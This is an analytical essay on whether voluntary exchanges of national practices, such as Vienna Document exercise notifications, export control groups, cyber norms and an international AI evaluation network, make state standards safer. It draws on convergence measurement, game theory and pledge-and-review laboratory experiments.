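# Do voluntary exchanges of national practices lead states to safer standards?

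## What governments exchange, and what counts as convergence

A voluntary exchange of national practices is an arrangement in which governments tell each other how they regulate or handle a danger, but none is legally required to change its own practice. Governments run such exchanges on military exercises, weapons exports, attacks on computer networks and, since 2024, advanced artificial intelligence. They often choose an exchange when they cannot agree on a treaty or do not want one. The usual hope is that officials who see how others deal with a danger will copy what works, making national practices both more alike and safer. Either outcome can occur without the other.

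### A notified exercise

In March 2026 Norway, which borders Russia, hosted a winter exercise called Cold Response with troops from other NATO countries. Norway and Russia both belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states also include Ukraine and the United States. The OSCE states have adopted the Vienna Document, a set of steps to make their armed forces more visible to one another. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state must notify the others of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, and must invite observers to any with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

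The Norwegian Armed Forces' *International Observers Follow Cold Response 2026* (2026) reports that Norway sent Russia a detailed written overview of the exercise in November 2025, and that Norwegian diplomats briefed Russia directly in Moscow and Vienna. On 18 February 2026, a Norwegian colonel briefed the other delegations in Vienna on the details. Norway's *Statement on Norwegian Exercise Cold Response 2026* (2026) gives the dates as 9 to 19 March and the area as southern Troms and northern Nordland. It lists about 11,850 people on land in Norway, or about 25,000 including naval forces and forces in Finland.

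The Vienna Document covers mainly ground forces. The exercise involved 11,850 troops that counted under it, which was enough to require Norway to give notice but too few to require it to invite observers. Norway invited some anyway. Seven came, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova and Serbia, and spent two days in the field with Norwegian and allied units. Norway reported afterwards that the exercise had gone as announced and that the observers had confirmed this. This is Norway's own account, and Norway had chosen whom to invite. Russia, the neighbour with the most reason to observe the exercise, was not among the four countries.

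A notice like this lets a neighbour that sees columns moving north compare them with the announced dates, places and numbers. If they match, the movement is probably what Norway says it is. If they do not, the neighbour can ask for an explanation, then for a meeting with Norway, and then for a meeting of all the OSCE states. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) describes the two aims as displaying a non-aggressive posture and letting others detect behaviour that does not fit it. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They are meant to prevent a war that starts from a misreading, not to make armies resemble each other.

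The duty to notify is only "politically binding". Governments have promised it to each other, but the promise is not a treaty and no court can enforce it. The notice did not oblige Norway to shrink, move or postpone the exercise. The exchange is voluntary in the sense used here because Norway owed its neighbours information about its practice but could still decide the practice itself.

### From notices to published reviews

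Notification is the least demanding form of exchange, since a state shares only a few facts about one event in advance. In self-reporting, a state regularly describes its standing practices. The OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes how officials meet in Vienna each December to hand over data on their forces, manpower and major weapons. They also share defence plans and budgets during the year. Each state still writes its own report and decides how to present it.

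A contact point is a named office or officer who will answer when another government calls. It is easy to set up, but it commits a state to reply when others choose and on subjects they choose. The Vienna Document has one for hazardous military incidents, such as a stray aircraft, where a neighbour may need an answer within minutes.

Shared lists and guidance require more of governments, because officials have to agree on a text and so take a position on what good practice is. The oldest type is the control list, an agreed list of goods whose export needs a government licence. A newer type is common advice on how to test AI models. Government bodies from several countries discussed this in San Diego in December 2025, and the US standards agency NIST reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs with little human involvement.

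In joint testing, bodies from several states run the same test on the same object and compare results. Each body has to show the others its tools and sometimes its mistakes. Peer review with published findings is the most demanding form of exchange. Officials from other states read the laws of the state under review, question its prosecutors or regulators, and publish what they think is wrong, usually with recommendations and a date for checking progress.

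The order is approximate. A state must accept up to three Vienna Document inspections a year, and these are about as intrusive as a peer review, but inspectors check facts and do not judge policy. Still, the order roughly matches what governments will accept from whom. Miotto, drawing on research into military activity in cyberspace, notes that states that distrust each other may well exchange information on doctrine and organisation but are unlikely to let each other observe exercises, while like-minded states are more open to both. Rivals therefore tend to keep to notices, reports and hotlines, and the forms that put the most pressure on national practice operate mainly among friendly states.

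### Five regimes

The best-known military confidence-building measures are those of the Vienna Document, under which the 57 OSCE states exchange data on their forces, give notice of large exercises, and host observers and inspectors. These commitments are political, not legal.

Export control groups are informal clubs of a few dozen supplier states each: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses. Members agree on control lists and share information about risky exports. No treaty binds them to the lists, and each government writes its own law and decides on each licence.

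The UN cyber norms are eleven expressly voluntary statements of responsible conduct, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly, where all UN members sit, endorsed them in 2015. States share their national views and measures and keep a worldwide directory of contact points.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here, the AI network) was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They share methods for evaluating AI systems and run joint tests, but membership does not oblige any of them to change its rules.

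The Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is a binding treaty that requires its more than forty parties to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The parties examine each other's laws and prosecutions on such bribery and publish the results.

The OECD case is therefore not a voluntary exchange, but it serves as a comparison. Its peer review is the most developed of the five and the only one backed by a legal duty. If review achieves little even there, exchanges without a treaty will probably achieve little too. Strong results may be partly due to the treaty, so voluntary exchanges might not match them.

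### Measuring convergence

*State of the art*, a survey of research on environmental policy by Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill, adopts the political scientist Daniel Drezner's definition of convergence as "the tendency of policies to grow more alike". Researchers measure convergence by scoring each state's policy on a common scale and checking whether the spread of the scores falls over time. They usually measure spread with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean score.

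Suppose three states have strictness scores of 2, 5 and 8, where a higher score means a stricter rule. The average is 5, and the differences from it are −3, 0 and 3. Their squares are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6, so the standard deviation is the square root of 6, or about 2.45. The table shows this starting point and three ways the scores might change.

| | Lax state | Middle state | Strict state | Average | Standard deviation |
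|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.45 |
| Levelling up | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.82 |
| Levelling down | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Lax state leaps ahead | 11 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |

Levelling up and levelling down reduce the standard deviation by the same amount, so by that measure the states converge equally in both cases. Upward convergence means that states become more similar while their average level of protection rises, so only levelling up qualifies. Even then, the strict state relaxes its rule from 8 to 7, so people there have less protection than before, although the average rises to 6.

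Catching up with a leader is different from a narrowing of the spread. In the last row the lax state has improved enough to overtake everyone, yet the spread is back at 2.45, so a study that used only the standard deviation would find no convergence. The gap between the lax state and the strictest one can mislead in the opposite direction. In levelling down it shrinks from 6 points to 2 only because the strict state has lowered its standards. One remedy is to fix the benchmark at the leader's original score of 8. The lax state's gap then shrinks from 6 to 3 in levelling up and stays at 6 in levelling down.

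Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009), in *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?*, distinguish homogeneity (whether policies become more alike), direction (whether they become stricter) and mobility (whether laggards catch up with or overtake the leaders). They also distinguish the adoption of a policy from its exact setting. If two states limit the same pollutant but one limit is ten times the other, a researcher who records only whether a limit exists will count their policies as identical. Agreement on having a rule is less demanding than agreement on the numbers, and they expect it to grow faster.

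The scores are a weak point in all such work. An emission limit is already a number, but someone has to score a licensing system or a duty to consult and decide how many points to deduct for an exemption. Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill warn against measuring only numerical policies just because they are easiest to put into a statistical model. This matters more for subjects like AI testing or cyber conduct, where very few policies are numerical.

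### Rules on paper, enforcement and conduct

A strictness score usually describes the text of a rule, but whether anyone is safer depends on what happens after the rule is written. An exchange can have an effect at three levels: the rules on paper (the laws and guidance a state adopts), enforcement (how officials apply them) and conduct (what states and firms do). For bribery, these are the statute that makes it a crime to bribe a foreign minister, the investigations and convictions under it, and the bribes that companies pay or refuse to pay. For exports, they are the control list in national law, the licences that officials refuse and the shipments that customs officers stop, and the goods that do or do not reach a weapons programme.

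Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer study only the policies governments adopt, which political scientists call policy outputs. They exclude outcomes, the effects a policy has in the world, because these depend on many other things and are only indirectly connected to the causes of convergence. This choice is sensible for explaining why laws become similar, but evidence of stricter laws does not show that the air is cleaner. The same limit applies to any exchange whose members measure its success by adopted texts.

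A change in rules, enforcement or conduct may not carry over to the others. Two states may pass the same model law, but if one gives its prosecutor no budget, it may open no cases while the other opens twenty a year. The difference in their rules has then fallen to zero while the difference in enforcement has grown. Enforcement figures are also ambiguous. Convictions may double because bribery has doubled or because detection has improved, and a country with no convictions may have very little bribery or may not be investigating it. Conduct can improve without a new law, because firms expect one or because their foreign customers demand better behaviour. A new law may simply write down what everybody was already doing, leaving conduct unchanged.

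The evidence for a claim therefore has to come from the same level as the claim. Comparing statutes can support a claim that an exchange changed them, but a claim that it reduced the danger needs evidence about conduct. That evidence is the hardest to collect, because people who pay bribes, smuggle parts or break into networks try to leave no record.

### What would have happened anyway

Rules, enforcement and conduct may all improve after an exchange begins, but to credit the exchange we need to know what the same states would have done without it. This unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual, and the effect of the exchange is the difference between it and what happened.

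A Belarusian case shows the difficulty. Belarus first announced that its part of Zapad 2025, a joint exercise with Russia, would involve around 13,000 troops near the borders of NATO countries. According to Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025), it later halved the number and moved the drills deeper into the country. *Set of measures taken by Belarus to make Zapad 2025 army exercise* (2025), a report by the state news agency BelTA, cites a defence official who said the change was meant to reduce tensions, and gives a final figure of 6,850 participants. Belarus notified the other OSCE states in December 2024 and reduced the exercise the following April, which is the order one would expect if the exchange had helped.

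Belarus might also have halved the exercise because it wanted better relations with the West for its own reasons. The cut took the exercise below the threshold for inviting observers, but Belarus still invited them from every OSCE state, which makes evasion a less likely motive. Chatham House cautiously describes Belarus as taking, "or at least claiming to take", steps to reduce escalation. Nobody can know how large Zapad 2025 would have been without the Vienna Document, so it is uncertain whether the document contributed to the reduction.

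The same problem arises when national laws become more alike. Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill list five causes of convergence, only one of which is communication between governments. States may respond independently to the same problem, as when several countries with smog each restrict exhaust fumes. International law may oblige them to adopt the same rule. A powerful state or organisation may impose it, or competition for trade and investment may push them towards it. Several of these causes usually operate at once. The cause of the preliminary consensus at the San Diego meeting is similarly unclear, since NIST's account says it reflected many efforts already under way at NIST's own AI testing centre. Other governments may have moved towards American practice, or all of them may have reached similar methods separately.

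A medical researcher would avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. Nobody can randomly assign governments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and there are fewer than two hundred states. The nearest substitute is to compare members with non-members over the same years. If members' scores rise from 4 to 6 while non-members' scores rise from 4 to 5.5, the estimated effect is 2 minus 1.5, or half a point. This estimate assumes that members would have risen by 1.5 had they stayed outside, which is doubtful if the states that join are already more inclined to improve (the selection effect). It also assumes that the exchange did not affect non-members. But non-members can read published guidance and copy it, and the more they copy, the smaller the measured effect becomes. If the advice spread to every state, the comparison could show no effect even though the exchange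 had improved standards everywhere.

Researchers can also ask the officials involved what their governments would have done without the exchange. Officials know details that data sets don't record, such as which draft the minister had before the meeting. But they also have reasons to credit a forum they helped build, or to present a concession to foreign pressure as their own idea.

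## What game theory predicts when states only exchange information

Nobody can observe what governments would have done without an exchange, so it helps to work out beforehand what an exchange should change, and when. One way to do this is with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest version, two states each pick a safe or a lax practice, with no court or police force above them. A payoff is a number that represents how much a state values a result. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each is for one state.

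| Problem | Both safe | Safe while the other is lax | Lax while the other is safe | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Assurance | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Free-riding | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

### Three games

In a pure coordination game, states care only about choosing the same standard, as when two navies choose a radio frequency for distress calls or two agencies choose a format for accident reports. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if they match and 1 if they don't. Once one state announces its choice, the other does best by following, and neither gains by lying, because a mismatch would lower the liar's payoff too. Exchanging information is therefore enough to make them converge, but they may converge on the laxer standard, because both get 3 whichever one they share.

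In the assurance problem, each state prefers the safe course if it trusts the other to take it too. Suppose two states are deciding whether to test a dangerous technology fully before using it. If both test, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one tests, it gets 0, because it falls behind and is still exposed to the other's accidents, while the other gets 3. If neither tests, each gets 2.

Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that the other will be safe. Being safe is worth 4p on average, and being lax is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Safety is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. A state that estimates p at 0.5 stays lax (2 for safety against 2.5 for laxity), although it would much prefer that both were safe. At 0.8 it chooses safety (3.2 against 2.8). An exchange of information can move a state's estimate across the 2/3 threshold without changing any payoffs.

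Declarations alone may not convince a neighbour that it is safe to adopt the stricter standard. A lax state gets 3 if its neighbour is safe and only 2 if its neighbour is lax, so it also wants the neighbour to believe its reassurances. Suppose the neighbour initially puts the probability that a state is safe at one half, and then receives a reassuring report from it. If all safe states and a fraction f of lax states send such reports, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises that probability to 1/(1 + f). This reaches the required 2/3 only if f is one half or less. Inspections and joint tests help because a lax state finds them harder to fake than a written statement.

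Game theorists model the free-riding problem as a prisoner's dilemma. If both states are safe, each gets 3, and if both are lax, each gets 1. If only one is lax, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When a state expects the other to be safe with probability p, being safe is worth 3p and being lax is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Being lax is therefore worth 1 more for every value of p. Even perfect knowledge of the other state's practice changes only p, so each state still does better by being lax.

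People often disagree about which game describes a given danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups as two different games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by arming whatever others do, while in the second it prefers restraint if it expects others to show restraint.

Information has another use because states meet year after year. Dai's *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* traces much of the thinking on international institutions since the mid-1980s to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an institution reveals who has complied and the others respond through reciprocity or reputation. Suppose each state stays safe until it catches the other being lax, and is lax from then on. A lapse gains a state 1 at once (4 instead of 3) and, if discovered, loses it 2 in every later year (1 instead of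 3). Let q be the chance that a lapse is discovered and δ the weight a state gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Safety pays if 2qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q). The weight must therefore be at least one third if every lapse is discovered, and at least two thirds if one in four is.

In this version, better information makes safety easier to sustain only because the other state responds to a revealed lapse by returning to lax practice. In a group of many states, that response also hurts the members that kept their word.

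### Influence without penalties

In the free-riding problem, being unsafe is worth 1 more to a state than being safe, so an exchange without penalties would have to add more than 1 to the value of being safe to reverse the choice. A smaller addition helps in the assurance problem, where a state chooses safety if it thinks the other state is likely enough to do the same. Adding 0.5 to the value of being safe lowers the probability required from 2/3 to 1/2.

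Exchanges lead to safer standards most directly through learning. A regulator that finds out how a neighbour inspects its chemical plants with half the staff may conclude that safety costs less than it had thought. But learning can't remove a cost that comes from competition, such as the orders a country's exporters lose to rivals with laxer standards.

Governments may also learn what they want. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) describes treaty-making as a process in which states sometimes discover their interests, partly because ministries have to debate with each other before they negotiate with other states. Before the negotiations on the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, the US State Department drafted a position and nine other bodies cleared it, including the environment and space agencies. Preparing a report for a voluntary exchange could start a similar debate on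 a smaller scale, if the report goes to more than one ministry.

A government may copy other states' practices to win the regard of those it wants to be grouped with. This adds to the payoff for being safe, even if the practice itself brings the country nothing. But their regard depends on what they can see, and foreign officials can read a new law far more easily than they can observe how inspectors apply it. This kind of imitation should therefore change written rules more than enforcement or conduct.

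Shared professional views influence states more slowly. Officials and scientists who meet often may come to agree on what competent practice is, and then press for it at home. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Its influence depends on whether ministers listen to its advice, and on whether the experts' agreement survives negotiation with those who would pay to put it into practice.

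States can also trade knowledge for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's model in *The IAEA Solution*, a state that trails in a technology race agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is of certain sizes. In the free-riding game above, access to an exchange would have the same effect if it were worth more than 1 to members and they shut out lax states. This would no longer be a pure exchange of information, since exclusion is a penalty.

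### Kept promises and easy promises

Chayes and Chayes give a broader reason to expect results without penalties. They argue that states rarely break agreements on purpose, so most breaches call for help and discussion. They treat the tendency to comply as an assumption that statistics cannot prove or disprove, but they give reasons for it. Recalculating the costs and benefits of every commitment takes scarce staff time, bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and an official who proposes an open violation has to persuade everyone else. They also cite political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases where the United States seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

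When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that social and economic change takes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, required certain radars to be on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed. It later built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged this. The case suggests that regular discussion of what a rule means is useful, and that a state may deliberately exploit an unclear rule.

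Part of Chayes and Chayes's argument also applies to voluntary exchanges, because states can get help with staff and methods, and form habits, without a treaty. But the argument also relies on a sense of legal duty, which is missing or much weaker when governments have promised only to share information.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that most states keep most agreements. But because states choose which promises to make, they argue, a good record may show only that states promised what they were going to do anyway. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. To compare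 agreements fairly, Downs and colleagues look at "depth of cooperation", the distance between what an agreement requires and what its members would have done without it.

Some game theorists expect deeper agreements to need stronger penalties. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the promised cut gets larger. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

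Several of the cases Downs and colleagues discuss fit their argument. States made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals before ratifying the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required those cuts. The SALT agreements of the 1970s left both the United States and the Soviet Union room to increase their nuclear arsenals. The Mediterranean action plan, often cited as a triumph of scientific consensus, won agreement by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then rose. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War are harder for them to explain. One abolished a whole class of missiles in Europe and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, and neither contained penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That is plausible, but it also makes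 these agreements difficult to count as evidence for either side.

The two camps also interpret the success of oil tanker rules differently. For decades, tankers discharged oil at sea at three to thirty times the legal limit. After 1978, a new agreement required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can easily see, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of what Downs and colleagues call the managerial view, the position of Chayes and Chayes, cite the case as a model of their approach. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. The agreement worked because violations were easy to see and could be penalized, and a voluntary exchange usually lacks the penalties.

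Downs and colleagues concede that, in their judgement, changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they object that nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose. An exchange of practices is partly an attempt to do so, and their argument leaves open whether it can succeed.

### Screening and constraint

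Political scientists have debated the size of the selection effect using data from the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as buying imports. In records covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in about 26 percent of country-years and non-signatories in about 76 percent, an unadjusted gap of 50 points. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons, which accounted for countries' economic circumstances, estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 points.

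von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the change came too early. From about four years before signing, the share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 percent. This is unsurprising, since the Fund generally urged a country to sign only once it had removed its restrictions. She then estimated a statistical model that allows for unmeasured causes of both signing and good behaviour, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Signing still lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 points in a country's first year without them, but had almost no effect afterwards. She concluded that the treaty mainly screens: the effort of qualifying keeps out states that would not comply.

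Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. If a government improves its policy early because it intends to sign, the treaty deserves some credit for that improvement. They also objected that von Stein's model included a variable identifying countries that had already signed, which made signing almost perfectly predictable and the estimates unreliable. When they ran her model without the allowance for selection, her first-year estimate rose only from about 10 points to 14, so most of the difference from Simmons's result came from other modelling choices.

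Their own method paired each new signatory with a similar country that had not signed, matching on past restrictions, income, trade and other measures. Signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the year after signing, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points. However, they could match only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, and matching accounts only for measured differences. A real effect is likely in the early years, but its size is very uncertain.

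Screening makes the effect of an exchange harder to measure, but it can be useful to the states themselves. In the assurance problem, a state needs evidence that its neighbour will be safe. Membership provides that evidence if lax states seldom join, which is the condition on f again. A group keeps f low by requiring extensive preparation, but not if it admits any state willing to send a report. Easier entry brings in states that could learn something, so an exchange may have to choose between teaching laggards and providing evidence that its members are safe.

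### When disclosure does harm

An honest exchange can lower trust. If a state in the assurance problem believed with probability 0.8 that its neighbour tested a technology properly, and a frank report reduces that to 0.5, the state stops testing too. A frank report can also expose weaknesses, as when a government lists the power stations it has failed to protect. Governments that foresee these effects will report their strengths.

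In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled a race for a powerful technology in which states trade safety against speed. In their model, states that learn they are far apart in progress compete less, which can lower risk, but those that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety.

Even a safety warning can reveal a laboratory's progress to its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is well ahead, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after about 61 percent of public warnings. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose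 from this, and 18 percent of those with proof publish it, compared with 28 percent of other laboratories with proof.

Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if averting one is the laboratory's only reason to speak. But if the reward for publishing in the example is large enough, the rival always speeds up, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. At the example's smaller reward, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the rival's response to about 8 percent of public warnings. Ding's players are companies and the numbers are illustrative, but rival states face a similar choice. An exchange that rewards public disclosure with prestige could encourage too much of it, and private briefings may be safer even though they inform fewer people.

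States can also use disclosure to appear more committed than they are. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a government may sign an agreement, especially on human rights, to satisfy an audience at home or abroad with little intention of carrying it out. In the assurance problem, a lax state whose reports are convincing gets 3 instead of 2, and the neighbour that trusted it gets 0.

### Predictions to test

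Pure coordination problems are most likely to involve common formats and test methods. If a danger is a problem of this kind, game theory predicts that states will quickly adopt a common standard, keep to it without inspections and have little reason to hide their conduct. Practice should change almost as soon as the rules do, and states outside the exchange should copy the standard once it is published. The new standard may be no stricter than earlier ones, so a rise in average protection would suggest another cause.

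If states face an assurance problem, their conduct should follow evidence about what other states do. Verified information should have more effect than declarations. Moderately suspicious states should respond most, since very trusting states already act safely and very distrustful ones will still lack the trust they need to cooperate. Any breakdown in cooperation should be abrupt, because a few bad reports can lead one state to lapse, which gives the others reason to follow. Military notices between neighbours that both want to avoid war are probably an example of this kind of problem.

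If adopting safer standards is a free-riding problem, an exchange should change laws more than enforcement, and should change enforcement least where it would lose a country's own firms business. When a government refuses an export or prosecutes a bribe, its firms may lose the contract to a competitor. Compliance should be high for easy commitments and fall as they become more demanding, unless members can retaliate against, exclude or embarrass states that don't comply. Most of the improvement should come before a state joins, or appear equally in similar states that stay out.

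If incapacity and unclear rules are the main causes of failure, as Chayes and Chayes argue, poor and understaffed governments should do worst and should improve when they receive training, money or clearer guidance. If free-riding is the main cause, some of the worst records should belong to rich, capable states with a great deal to gain from it, and technical help should make little difference to them.

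## Laboratory and field experiments on pledges, review and shared evidence

Economists can assign some groups in a laboratory to a review and others to none, then compare the results, which nobody can do with governments. Most of the relevant experiments imitate climate talks, because the Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on a procedure called pledge and review. Each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions, publishes it and submits a new one every five years. Experts check its progress and identify areas for improvement, other countries discuss the findings, and all the parties periodically take stock of their total effort. A country that misses its target may face criticism, but the agreement sets no penalty. The procedure resembles a voluntary exchange with peer review because countries that join remain free to choose their targets, though they must take part in the review.

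### The public goods game

The experiments use versions of the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common project, which benefits everyone, including players who put in nothing. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, used a simple version for two players with 12 units each. Every unit put into the project pays each player 0.75, so the contributor loses 0.25 while the pair gains 0.5. If both contribute everything, each ends with 18, and if neither contributes, each keeps 12. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with 9 and the other with 21.

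A purely selfish player contributes nothing and free-rides on the others. Real players usually contribute something at first and less as the rounds go on. A common explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to and stop when others contribute less than expected.

### Review by grades

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, added the risk of a catastrophe to this game. They put 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, so a group had 100 chips. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, each chip cut the risk of that loss by 2 percentage points, until it reached zero at 100.

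A student who contributes a red chip above the 50 mark gives up €1 and gets back €0.05, plus an expected saving of €0.40 from the lower risk. The five members together gain €2.25. Each student would leave with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed.

The students first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each student then pledged a number of chips and finally contributed chips in two stages. After each stage, everyone could see everyone else's choices. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. Ten groups played without a review. In the other groups, students graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools, and saw each member's average grade. Ten groups did this after the pledges, nine between the two contribution stages, and ten at the end. The grades did not affect payment. After three practice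 rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money.

Review had its clearest effect on targets. Students proposed an average target of about 79 chips without a review, and about 13 chips more when they knew they would grade each other after the pledges or at the end. Pledges rose too, apparently because students pledged more when the group target was higher. But groups that graded after the pledges or midway did not contribute detectably more or less than groups without a review. Groups that graded at the end contributed 19 percent more, which lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That would be a valuable effect, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. With about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

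In every version, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. This pattern fits the prediction that in a free-riding problem, an exchange changes what states promise more than what they do. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review affected contributions only indirectly, by raising targets, pledges and expectations of others. This causal chain is less certain than the comparison between versions, because a cooperative student may both pledge and contribute more.

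Students initially gave better grades to peers who pledged a lot, because they had no other information to judge by. At the end, they gave those peers worse grades, because many had not kept their pledges. Students also graded their own conduct more leniently than their peers did, with an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6 (lower is better).

Seeing what others did could also reduce cooperation. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, while six contributed 50 or fewer and made the catastrophe certain. In those six groups, an average of 1.66 members contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the successful groups. Other members saw this and cut their own contributions in the second stage.

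In *Making and breaking promises*, Koch and Lange (2026) studied players who made pledges without knowing what it would cost to keep them. Review again raised pledges, but under this uncertainty it raised contributions only in groups whose members all had the same costs. Players graded each other mainly on how much they contributed and tended to ignore what it had cost them. If officials judge national practices in the same way, they may underrate the effort of poorer states.

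### Review with a veto

Review plays a stronger role in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2018), which models the Paris talks as a bargaining game. All countries simultaneously propose their own contributions, and each then accepts or rejects the whole set of pledges. If any country rejects the set, the agreement is delayed and all countries make new pledges.

If every country knows how much delay hurts the others, the threat of rejection does not raise pledges. Suppose all countries expect generous pledges. Each would accept slightly less generous ones now rather than wait, so any country can lower its own pledge a little without provoking a rejection. The same reasoning applies to the lowered pledges, and so on, until each country pledges only what it would have done anyway.

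This result changes when governments' patience is uncertain. Patience depends on elections, budgets and other business that nobody can fully predict when making a pledge. A country that lowers its pledge therefore risks having it rejected, so it pledges more than it would have alone. The pledges are still modest. If the uncertainty follows a symmetric distribution with a single peak, each country gives others' payoffs less than half the weight it gives its own.

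Modest pledges attract more members. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 countries, while nearly every country signed the Paris Agreement. Harstad shows that larger membership can more than make up for weaker pledges, though a small group with deep commitments may do better if few additional countries could join. Modest pledges are also easier to keep without penalties.

Lippert and Tremewan tested a simplified form of Harstad's model with 310 participants in Auckland, who each played 20 rounds with changing partners. In three of the four versions, the two players made pledges and then voted on them. If both accepted, the pledges automatically became contributions. If either refused, the project did not go ahead and each player received a fallback payment. In one version the fallback was 12 for everyone. In the other two it was randomly set at 6 or 18 for each player, and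 players learned the amounts before pledging in one version and after pledging in the other. Only the version in which they learned the amounts after pledging has the uncertainty that Harstad's model needs.

| Version | Predicted pledge | Average pledge | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges or vote | none | none | 2.6 |
| Vote, fallback of 12 | 0 to 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Vote, random fallback known before pledging | 2 to 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
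| Vote, random fallback learned after pledging | 12 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

Payoffs were about 10 percent higher in all three versions with a vote than in the one without. The result is clearest for the fixed fallback, where theory predicted almost no benefit, but average contributions were more than double those in the game without a vote and did not decline over the 20 rounds. The payoffs with random fallbacks are harder to interpret, because a player who draws 18 can reject the pledges and keep the 18. Even if everyone pledged nothing and voted selfishly, the average payoff would be 13.5, slightly above the 13.3 that players earned without a vote.

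Lippert and Tremewan attribute the unexpected success with the fixed fallback to conditional cooperators. In the ordinary game, a player who contributes everything ends with 9 if the partner contributes nothing. With a vote, the same player can pledge everything, see the partner's pledge, and reject a bad deal to get 12. A high pledge therefore carries no risk, and a partner's low pledge in one round is no reason to pledge less in the next. The vote also lets players punish a stingy partner at little loss to themselves. A player who has pledged 12 to a partner's 6 loses 1.5 by voting no, while the partner loses 7.5.

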